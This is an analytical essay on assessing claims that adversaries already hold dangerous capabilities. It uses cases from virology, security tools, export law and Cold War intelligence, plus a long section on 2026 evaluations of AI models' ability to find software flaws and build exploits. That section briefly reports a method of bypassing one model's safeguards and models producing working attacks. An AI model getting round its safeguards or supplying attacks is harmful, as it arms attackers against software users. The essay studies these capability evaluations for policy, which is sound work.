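# How to Judge the Argument That Adversaries Already Have a Dangerous Capability

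## The argument and what it is used to justify

People often defend risky work in science, computer security and artificial intelligence by claiming that an adversary already has a dangerous capability, or soon will. They want to publish, release or build something, and they argue that holding back would protect nobody. The claim is sometimes true and sometimes badly exaggerated, and occasionally people have made it true by acting on it.

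In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues published a step-by-step account of assembling horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and critics feared that the paper would show others how to remake smallpox. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," Evans replied, according to CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*.

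Software that breaks into computers has raised the same dispute for decades. In 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let people on an open wireless network take over strangers' accounts on sites such as Facebook. In *Firesheep, a day later*, Butler and Gallagher (2010) listed tools that had exploited the same weakness since 2007 and wrote that Firesheep did "the exact same thing", only with a simpler interface.

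In AI, the adversary in this argument is usually a country. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

Evans was talking about what other scientists could do, Butler and Gallagher about tools already in circulation, and Johnson about a lead that a rival might take. These claims support different arguments.

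### Terms

Dual-use work is work that people can use for good or harm. A method for building a poxvirus, for example, may yield a vaccine or a weapon. The term is also used in export law. In 2013, an amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on intrusion software as a dual-use item. Researchers and vendors protested that the rule hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, and the United States declined to implement it as first written (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*).

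An adversary is any party that would use a capability to harm the people we are trying to protect. The word covers both foreign intelligence services and lone criminals with laptops, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the other. A capability is the power to produce a stated effect with the people, materials and money a party actually has available. Deployment means using that capability. A state can have a working weapon design without fielding any weapons, and a company can train an AI model and keep it in-house.

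The adversary claim is the factual statement that a named adversary has a capability or will have it by a given date. A recommendation such as "we should publish" or "we should build" doesn't follow from it without at least one more premise.

### Four versions of the argument

In the no-added-harm version, the arguer defends a release on the ground that it changes little:

1. Adversaries have the capability already, or will have it whatever we do.
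2. Nobody else who gains the capability from our release will do much harm with it.
3. Therefore our release adds little harm.

Arguers often leave the middle premise unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich describes the usual case for publishing attack tools. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, say they only recreate what the best intrusion groups already know. Bejtlich replies that those groups are few and do not attack everyone, whereas a public tool reaches every criminal who wants it. Firesheep fits this pattern. By its makers' account, mostly technically skilled people had used the earlier tools, and Firesheep passed 129,000 downloads in just over a day. The horsepox dispute depends on the same premise. Evans said that many scientists could make a poxvirus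 without a blueprint, but Inglesby (2018) objected in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publishing the method lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. Both can be right, since a method that experts do not need may still help people who are not yet experts.

The matching version is an argument for acquiring something:

1. An adversary has the capability.
2. This puts us at a disadvantage that we can remove only by having the capability too.
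3. The disadvantage outweighs the cost and danger of acquiring it.
4. Therefore we should acquire it.

The word "only" needs defending here. There is a serious case for it with nuclear weapons, because a state that can retaliate may deter an attack. For other threats, the remedy is often something different. Vaccines protect people against smallpox, and a second stock of the virus in friendly hands does not make anyone immune. Butler and Gallagher held that the one correct response to account hijacking was for websites to encrypt all their traffic.

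In the defence version, the arguer wants the capability as an object of study:

1. An adversary has the capability, or will have it.
2. We cannot learn to protect against it without building or studying it ourselves.
3. Defenders will use what we learn, and it will help them more than our work helps attackers.
4. Therefore we should build or study it.

Bejtlich grants that this sometimes works as intended: researchers publish a tool, testers use it on a client, and the client repairs the fault. But intruders can pick up the same tool and reach the client first. Defenders also don't always act on what they learn. Butler and Gallagher complained that after each of Firesheep's predecessors appeared, the press took notice, people forgot and very little changed. They took this as a reason to make a tool that nobody could ignore, but the same history also shows that three years of publication equipped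 attackers and moved few websites to act. Happe and colleagues argue that researchers should withhold tools that lower the barrier to misuse significantly more than they aid defence, even though many hackers believe in publishing everything.

The urgency version adds a clock:

1. An adversary will have the capability by a certain date.
2. If we get there first, we gain an advantage that we would lose by arriving later.
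3. Hurrying will get us there in time, and the care we give up is worth less than the advantage.
4. Therefore we should hurry.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the best-known current example, the case for being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). They find four assumptions in it: such AI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let its owner dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that owner is, and some other actor is racing or probably will. Only the last is a claim about an adversary. Even if it is true, the case for racing could still fail, for example because coming first does not bring dominance.

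They represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which only the order of the scores matters. If both sides hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so it makes no difference whether the rival is racing. Yet people who use the argument generally talk as if it made all the difference. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down but cannot unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. Anyone who means this sincerely would slow down if China did, and so does not accept the prisoner's dilemma scores. For that person, the case for racing depends entirely on the adversary claim, yet many of Thompson's informants began by disclaiming expertise on China ("I'm not a China expert,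 but…").

### Why evidence for one version may not support another

All four versions start from a claim about an adversary, so it is easy to use evidence for one to support another. But the matching version requires only one dangerous adversary with the capability, while for the no-added-harm version the arguer must account for everyone the release would reach. Proof that a single intelligence service has an attack tool may therefore be a fair reason to study the tool but no reason to post it online.

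Whether it is cautious to assume that adversaries already have a capability also depends on what the assumption is used to justify. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of concern about their use in cyberattacks. The security executive Edgard Capdevielle told SC Media that "we must assume that our adversaries already have access" to frontier models or to ones nearly as powerful. This assumption is sound for planning defences, because a defender who turns out to be wrong has merely over-prepared. But it is a reckless reason to release something, because if the assumption is wrong, the release gives adversaries a capability they lacked.

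In response to the same episode, more than 100 security specialists signed an open letter that combined several versions of the argument. According to SC Media, they argued that the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had alarmed the government gave access only to code review, which other models could also do, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). This is the no-added-harm version, which anyone can test by running the models side by side. They also argued that programmers need AI to repair flaws before adversaries find them, which is the defence version with added urgency. They thought it likely that the Chinese government had private capabilities beyond the published ones, a claim no outsider can test.

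One critic, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other", and they are certainly in tension. If freely available models do the same job, attackers gain little from Fable, but defenders also lose little without it. The signatories can resolve this only by arguing that what attackers could extract from the model is commonplace but what defenders get out of it is special, and each claim needs its own evidence. Alex Stamos, who led the letter, partly drew this distinction when he told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstrated flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

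A test by the security start-up Aisle supports one version of the argument and weakens another. According to R Street, a think tank, Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the relevant piece of code from an operating system in which an earlier Mythos model had found a serious flaw. All eight detected it. This supports the argument that a model with this particular skill adds little harm, but weakens the argument that defenders must have the restricted model to find such flaws. The result doesn't show whether the cheap models can search a whole system unaided or carry out an attack.

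People who accept the same forecast can still support opposite policies. Writers in CyberScoop and Just Security agree that rivals will soon match Mythos and that restrictions on access can therefore only be temporary. One reader may conclude that restriction is pointless, while another may decide it is worthwhile because it gives defenders the months they need for repairs.

### Two ways of being wrong

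A false alarm is a claim about an adversary that people believed but that was untrue or much exaggerated. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives two examples. One is the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American experts feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. The other is the Nazi atomic bomb, fear of which drove many of the scientists who urged the United States to build its own. But in June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash programme, which the experts thought would take three or four years. The American project absorbed 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in 1944, and secrets stolen from it sped up the Soviet bomb. According to the article, the scientists were still right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany.

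The reverse error is a missed programme, in which an adversary has a capability that others fail to see or underestimate. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded a secret programme to make them. Western governments grasped its scale only after insiders defected. Those who miss a programme lose years in which they could have prepared vaccines, detectors or repairs.

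Whether it is worse to wrongly believe the claim or to wrongly reject it depends on what the claim is used to justify. When it is used to justify matching the adversary, a government that wrongly believes it wastes money and may start a race, while one that wrongly rejects it can leave its country undefended. When it is used to argue that sharing research adds no harm, a laboratory that wrongly believes it arms the adversary, and wrongly rejecting it can keep useful research from doctors and engineers without making anybody safer.

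### Marginal risk and the security dilemma

Marginal risk is the expected harm if an action goes ahead minus the expected harm if it does not. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' safety policies, describes the measure as generally sensible, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Firesheep added a great deal of risk relative to a world with no hijacking tools. If the baseline includes its predecessors, it added whatever harm came from putting the attack within reach of many more people. GovAI notes that some harms grow with the number of users, so a product no more dangerous than its competitor can still increase total harm. An adversary claim covers only what one party could do without the release, which is just part of the baseline.

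A security dilemma arises when a step that one side takes to protect itself makes the other side feel less safe. A country builds missiles to deter its neighbour. The neighbour can't tell deterrence from preparation for war, so it builds more missiles, which the first country takes as proof that it was right to worry. Even restraint can look threatening. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who saw an attempt to contain China both in American calls to slow AI development and in American refusals to do so. State media may not reveal what Chinese leaders privately believe, but the article shows how easily a rival can interpret either policy as hostile. The security dilemma seriously complicates the matching and urgency versions of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue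 that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If so, whether the adversary claim holds depends partly on what the people making it do next.

To apply the tests, an assessor first states the claim so that evidence could refute it, weighs the evidence, allows for programmes that nobody has seen, and estimates when the adversary would have the capability. The assessor then works out what their own side's action would add and whether acting on the claim would help make it true. After that, the assessor chooses a response, a standard of proof and a review date.

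## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

"They already have it" is too vague to be proved false. A doubter can't tell what evidence would count against it, and the person making the claim can retreat under questioning from "they can do this" to "they know about this". The remedy is to write the claim out in full:

*According to [source], [adversary] can [perform this task], at [this level of possession], succeeding [this often], for [this much money, labour and time], by [this date].*

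Butler and Gallagher's defence of Firesheep, stated this way, is roughly that by 2010 technically skilled people could take over strangers' accounts on open wireless networks, using tools that had circulated since 2007. That claim was true and easy to check. The same claim about "anyone who can install a browser add-on" was false until Firesheep appeared. The dispute over the release was largely about which group the claim should describe.

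The description of the task needs the same care, and it should include what the adversary starts with. "Finding flaws in software" might mean spotting a mistake in twenty lines of code that somebody else has picked out, or searching several million lines with no hint that anything is wrong.

The claim should state reliability and cost together because an adversary can often make up for a low success rate with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A method that works 5 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Repeated attempts help only an adversary who can recognise a success and survive the failures, and someone attacking a well-watched network may get only one attempt.

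A claim needs a date, because otherwise people can repeat it indefinitely, and a source, so that readers can judge how the speaker knows it and what they stand to gain. Before gathering evidence, the assessor should also write down an observation that would show the claim to be false. Sometimes no outsider could make such an observation, as with the suspicion that the Chinese government has AI capabilities beyond the published ones. That suspicion may be right, but it should be given a probability and not presented as a finding.

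### Four levels of possession

An adversary said to have a capability may know that something can be done, have done it once, be able to do it reliably, or be using it at scale. A published paper is evidence that the adversary knows it can be done. Showing that the adversary has done it requires one confirmed success, and showing that they can do it reliably requires a run of attempts with the failures counted. If they were using it at scale, we would expect to see trained users, supplies and effects in the world. People often present evidence that an adversary knows something can be done as though it proved the adversary can do it reliably.

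Nuclear weapons show how far apart the levels can be. Everyone has known since 1945 that an atomic bomb is possible, and much of the physics is public. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California had three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons try to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. They succeeded on paper, but they had no plutonium and did not have to machine any.

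Turning a design into a working bomb requires, among other things, tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send in a document. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it by doing the work, usually beside someone who already knows how.

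*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had expected otherwise. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

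The Soviet bomb project is about as direct a historical test as we have of how much documents help. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) relates that in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb with a detailed diagram. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal. But the Soviets had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so we can't attribute the whole delay to missing know-how.

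Livermore's early history is a cleaner case, because money and materials were not the obstacle. The United States founded the laboratory in 1952 and gave its designers all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower that held the device. The designers had insisted on novel designs and materials, however, which complicates the case. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, apparently with little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own.

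Scholars disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and making them again would partly require reinventing them. Dennis is more cautious. He writes that the lack probably won't stop a programme, but the programme will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The record fits his view better, since the Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons. An adversary who has only the documents is therefore closer to the capability, and an assessor should state how much work remains.

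The gap between reading about a technique and being able to use it also shrinks as people build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Software can also replace skill in computer attacks, as Firesheep did, but scientists still argue about how far know-how limits the making of biological viruses. So an assessor should ask whether an adversary who has read about a technique also has a tool that supplies the necessary skill.

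### The legal test of foreign availability

American export law has contained a formal version of this exercise for decades. A company barred from selling something abroad may argue that foreign buyers can get it elsewhere, which is the no-added-harm version of the argument. In *Part 768*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sets out what the company must show. The procedure covers goods, software and technology that the government controls for national security reasons, and a claim of "foreign availability" must meet all four criteria.

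| Criterion | What it means | Evidence that BIS has found useful |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness report of the item in operation there |
| From a non-US source | A supplier outside US jurisdiction provides it | Manufacturers' names, a list showing where the components come from |
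| In sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US control ineffective; for a hostile country, enough to meet its military needs | Signs of serial production, foreign inventories, a market analysis |
| Of comparable quality | It matches the US item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and whatever else prompted the control | A sample, statements from users, a comparison by an independent laboratory |

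A company making the claim must first submit "reasonable evidence", which the regulation defines as relevant and credible information. BIS normally wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. It then collects its own evidence, including intelligence, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within four months. Few people who say "they already have it" in public debate have had to produce such evidence.

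A successful claim has narrow consequences. If the company was appealing against a refused licence, it gets approval only for the items, countries and quantities it named. The President can also keep a control in place despite a finding that an adversary can get the item, for six months at first and up to twelve more. During that time the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. BIS may reopen a finding when conditions change.

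The criteria work better for machine tools than for knowledge. Quantity means little for software, since one copy of an open-weight model can supply the whole world. Criminals also can't get a model that a foreign intelligence agency keeps to itself, however many copies the agency has. The test applies to what one country can obtain for its armed forces, so someone defending a public release would have to repeat it for every other group that might do harm.

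The most famous American dispute over foreign availability was about encryption. During the 1990s, US companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and officials feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. In November 1996, the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but a presidential memorandum exempted it from any mandatory foreign availability review. The exemption is still in force.

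Both sides therefore used surveys as evidence. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. They found most of the new products through web searches. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms, with keys longer than the 56 bits of the older DES standard. The researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

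The survey did well on two of the four criteria, clearly showing that foreign makers existed and were offering their products for sale. It was weaker on quality, because only about one product in five was strong, and a label is poor evidence of security. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, warned that some foreign products might be less secure than their makers claimed and that customers had no way to tell. The survey was also weak on quantity, because a count of products does not show how many people used them. The same government study found that American software still dominated world markets.

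US officials argued that export controls on encryption could still work because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the countries able to make it were mostly friendly. Companies opposed to the controls had shown that foreigners could make strong encryption reliably, and the government replied that most of the world was not yet using it. These claims were about different levels of capability, so both could be true. But the government's position was weakening, partly because of its own policy. Hoffman and colleagues quote a report by advisers to the Commerce Department on Brokat, a German company that broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. It soon held half the European market. The United States later relaxed the rules, and by 2006 exporters could send most commercial encryption almost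 anywhere after a single technical review.

The procedure seems to have been neglected for a long time. In June 2026 its text still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all members of NATO, among the "controlled countries", and provided for consultation with "the former COCOM regime", a Western export-control body of the Cold War. The four criteria are still a good checklist, but there is little sign that anyone has had to meet them recently.

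### Could small open models do what Mythos did?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives as its main example a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server. After one request to look for flaws, the model searched hundreds of files, found this flaw and wrote a working attack without further human help. An independent company had used Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, to write an attack on the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

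Critics answered within days that small open-weight models already did the same. If so, the restriction protected nobody. The critics' evidence was Aisle's eight-out-of-eight result on this FreeBSD flaw. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder Fort, reported tests of six open-weight models and two others, though R Street's account described all eight as open-weight. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies price AI models.

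But "the same" covered several different tasks. Fort himself divides the work into searching a large body of code, recognising a flaw in the right place, telling real flaws from false alarms, repairing them and, for an attacker, building a working attack. His test covered recognition. The models were given the right function and an explanation of where its data came from, but they had no tools and could not run code. Fort calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search. On a second, subtler flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system OpenBSD, only one of the eight models recovered the full reasoning, and one declared the code robust.

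A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort tested this by running six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. A flag was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on flawed code as on repaired code. At those rates, if one function in a hundred were flawed, a flag would raise the chance that a function was flawed from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Repaired code is a hard test because it looks so much like the original, and one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, got every run right. Still, commenters in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* had good reason to complain that Fort had given the models the flawed function instead of making them search for it in a larger body of code. They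 also noted that none of the models had built a working attack.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep gave five models the entire file containing a flaw, with a plain request to find it. Each model had eight runs on each of two flaws. Three were leading commercial models, and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer. On the FreeBSD file, DeepSeek never named the right function, and Qwen named it once, after first proposing a different bug.

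Semgrep's summary that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints" overstates its results. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight whole-file runs. It was never the first suggestion, but a reader who checked every suggestion would have reached the flaw. When the models got only the relevant function, the three commercial ones flagged the FreeBSD flaw every time and Qwen did so in seven of eight runs. Semgrep's text reports no successes for DeepSeek on that test, but its run-by-run table shows four. Eight runs is also a small sample. Eight failures in a row are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 31 percent, and an attacker with a cheap model can try far more than eight times.

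Aisle responded to the charge of preselection by building a scanner that reads every file in a project. In Fort's *System Over Model*, the models first write a briefing on each file, then look for flaws, and then question their own findings over several rounds. Three open-weight models were in both this test and the earlier one on repaired code. With the scanner, their false alarms on repaired code fell from four runs in nine to one in nine, but they caught the real flaw in only six runs of nine, down from all nine. Aisle wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, so its designers knew what kind of mistake to look for.

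The previously unreported bugs that the scanner found are better evidence. Fort ran it over the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, a very cheap commercial model that is not open-weight. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Aisle's staff, helped by AI coding assistants, reviewed the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All of Aisle's experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

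In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar repeated the exercise by running Aisle's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a home computer's graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the showpiece flaw. When the scanner was run repeatedly on the file containing that flaw, one model caught it in all 17 runs, and the other kept it through the checking stage in 11 of 14. False positives were a bigger problem. Of 30 findings that the first model had passed as valid, only one was a real defect, and it was not the showpiece flaw. An extra filtering step cut the 30 findings to five.

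Aisle has also used its commercial system to find three serious flaws in FreeBSD, which the FreeBSD project fixed on 29 April. People again did part of the work, as researchers confirmed the flaws and one of them wrote the demonstration. Fort later narrowed the claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, arguing that Aisle matches Mythos at finding flaws but not claiming that it does so at writing attacks. He counts three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws for each company, and five for Aisle against one for Anthropic in an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL. These tallies are weak evidence about relative ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found, so most of its results could not yet appear in public records. The tallies are also weak evidence about small open models, because Aisle's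 system uses many models, which have included Anthropic's.

The evidence on building attacks clearly pointed the other way. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos used 21 of them to take full control of the program, and no other model did this with any of them under the same conditions. Cheng and colleagues work with Anthropic's models and ran those models in the test themselves, but the benchmark's makers checked the transcripts.

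The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded one.

With the blanks filled in, the critics' claim becomes several claims that fared very differently in the spring of 2026.

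| Restated claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Given the right function, small open-weight models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw | All six in Fort's first test did; Qwen did in seven of eight Semgrep runs | Well supported |
| They can also tell flawed code from repaired code | Most failed when asked directly; with the scanner, three open models gave one false alarm in nine runs | Supported only with a scanner built for the job |
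| Given a whole file and a plain request, they can find the flaw | No correct answer in 16 Semgrep runs on the FreeBSD file | Not supported |
| With a scanner and someone to check the results, they can find it among many files | clearbluejar's first runs missed it; repeated runs on the right file caught it | Partly supported |
| Cheap models and skilled reviewers can find new flaws in a whole operating system | Fort's scan of FreeBSD, with a commercial model | Supported, at low cost |
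| A small open-weight model can find a flaw and build a working attack unaided | Nobody has shown it, and Fort does not claim it | Not supported |

Which of these claims matters depends on the adversary. An intelligence service has skilled reviewers and can build its own scanner, so Aisle's results are a fair reason to think the service could already find flaws of this kind without Mythos. A criminal without those skills could do so only if the last claim were true. Such a criminal also had the most to gain from access to Mythos, since Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

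These verdicts also apply only to the time when they were made. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within six to twelve months, a period that began in November 2026. Anyone who repeats or denies the critics' claim now needs new tests on current models.

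## Weighing the evidence that an adversary has the capability

After writing the claim out in full, an assessor can weigh each relevant report by asking how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A report with a ratio near one should not change anyone's mind, however alarming it sounds, because it would be about equally likely either way.

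Suppose an assessor gives a 30 percent chance that a rival has a large missile force, and then a source reports one. The source would report a large force 80 percent of the time if it existed and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. In 1,000 such cases, 300 rivals would have the force, and the source would report it in about 240 of those cases. It would also report one in about 420 of the 700 cases where there was none. So about 240 of the 660 reports would be correct, and the assessor's estimate should rise from 30 percent to only about 36 percent.

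Suppose a search for the force then finds nothing. Such a search would miss a real force 10 percent of the time and would find nothing 95 percent of the time when there was none. In the other 5 percent, the searchers would mistake something else for a missile site. An empty search would therefore follow 24 of the 240 correct alarms and 399 of the 420 false ones. The force is real in only 24 of those 423 cases, so the assessor's estimate of the probability that it exists falls to about 6 percent.

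The same calculation is quicker in odds, where each report multiplies the starting odds by its likelihood ratio: 3/7 × 0.80/0.60 × 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.06. The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, so three senators who repeat one briefing count as one report.

These numbers are invented, and in a real dispute many of them will be guesses. Writing them down still shows which guess matters most. Here it is the 10 percent chance that the search would miss a real force. If that chance were 50 percent, the assessor's final estimate would be 23 percent instead of 6.

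### Kinds of evidence

The table ranks the common kinds of evidence by how much a typical example should change an assessor's judgment. The ranking has exceptions, such as when a clear photograph outweighs a doubtful sample.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Observed use | The adversary has done it at least once | Victims may blame the wrong party |
| A captured or tested item | What the thing does when outsiders measure it | The sample may be untypical, and it does not show how many exist |
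| Photographs and other sensor records | Something of a certain size stands in a certain place | Analysts must infer its purpose, and cameras miss what they do not cover |
| Defectors and agents | Plans, failures and organisation that no camera records | They may lie or know only a part, as with some of the sources on Iraq's weapons |
| The adversary's boasts | What the adversary wants others to believe | A leader may boast with or without the capability |
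| Inference from what the adversary could build | An upper limit | Being able to build something is not a decision to build it |
| Inference from what we would do in its place | A guess worth testing | The adversary may have other aims and other problems |

The last two kinds of evidence belong mostly in the starting probability, which analysts set before any report arrives, and it is a mistake to count them as new confirmation. A factory has the same floor space whether it is busy or half idle, so its size is weak evidence of what the managers have chosen to make.

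Open-weight AI models belong in the second row, because outsiders can test them. A score that a laboratory announces for a model nobody else can use is closer to a boast. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that an adversary can fake AI advances fairly easily and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to copy them.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of bombers that could reach the United States. In an account reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in July 1955. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory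 with the help of captured German photographs. They assumed that the factory had two shifts of workers, that a second factory would follow, and that production would speed up with practice as it had at American aircraft makers.

The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviets could have 500 such bombers in four or five years. Americans also calculated that the Soviets would need about that many to hit their presumed targets.

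CIA economists, who had learned to read factory markings in other Soviet industries, looked at the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. The Air Force's figures could be right only if the factory built bombers in batches of ten. The economists found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, and concluded that the batches were of five. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. That worry was reasonable, but arithmetic can settle it. If the batches were of ten and planes were photographed at random, the chance that *n* planes would all have numbers ending in 0 to 4 is 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten planes. A second marking gave the date of manufacture. About as much time had passed between planes 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the factory had probably had no time to build planes 25 to 29.

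The Air Force had inferred how many bombers the Soviets were building from how many they could build, and had inferred that capacity from a belief about what the Soviets wanted. The agencies dropped their forecast of a large bomber force in 1957, but Kaplan argues that they kept the belief and now assumed the Soviets would build the same striking force out of missiles.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a warhead from one continent to another, and in the 1950s nobody could stop one after launch. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the first successful test. That autumn the Soviets launched the first two satellites, beginning with Sputnik, from the same test range. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviets would have up to ten missiles with trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a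 year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

The analysts had good evidence of Soviet skill, including at least 300 firings of shorter-range missiles since 1953 with few apparent failures. But they had seen only four launches of the big rocket, two of which had carried the satellites. The intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff thought that the other two had also been satellite tests and that the ICBM test programme had not yet begun. The analysts had also "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles and then estimated how soon the Soviets could have that many, so the 500 was not a finding. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence had in effect taken its number for bombers and reused it for ICBMs.

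Well-qualified people accepted the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. The CIA's review of its forecasts (1959) shows that in August 1958 it expected the Soviets to have that many probably in 1962 and possibly in 1961. George Kistiakowsky of Harvard, who became President Eisenhower's science adviser in 1959, agreed with the figure. According to *Memorandum From Briber to Killian*, Kistiakowsky also thought the Soviets would "quite certainly" have closer to 100 than to ten by the end of 1959.

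The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Two senior CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The agencies had some reason to trust Soviet announcements, because earlier ones had generally proved true. But those had concerned tests, which American instruments could partly detect, so a false announcement risked exposure. Nobody outside could see into the missile factories, so Khrushchev could safely claim mass production whether or not it was happening.

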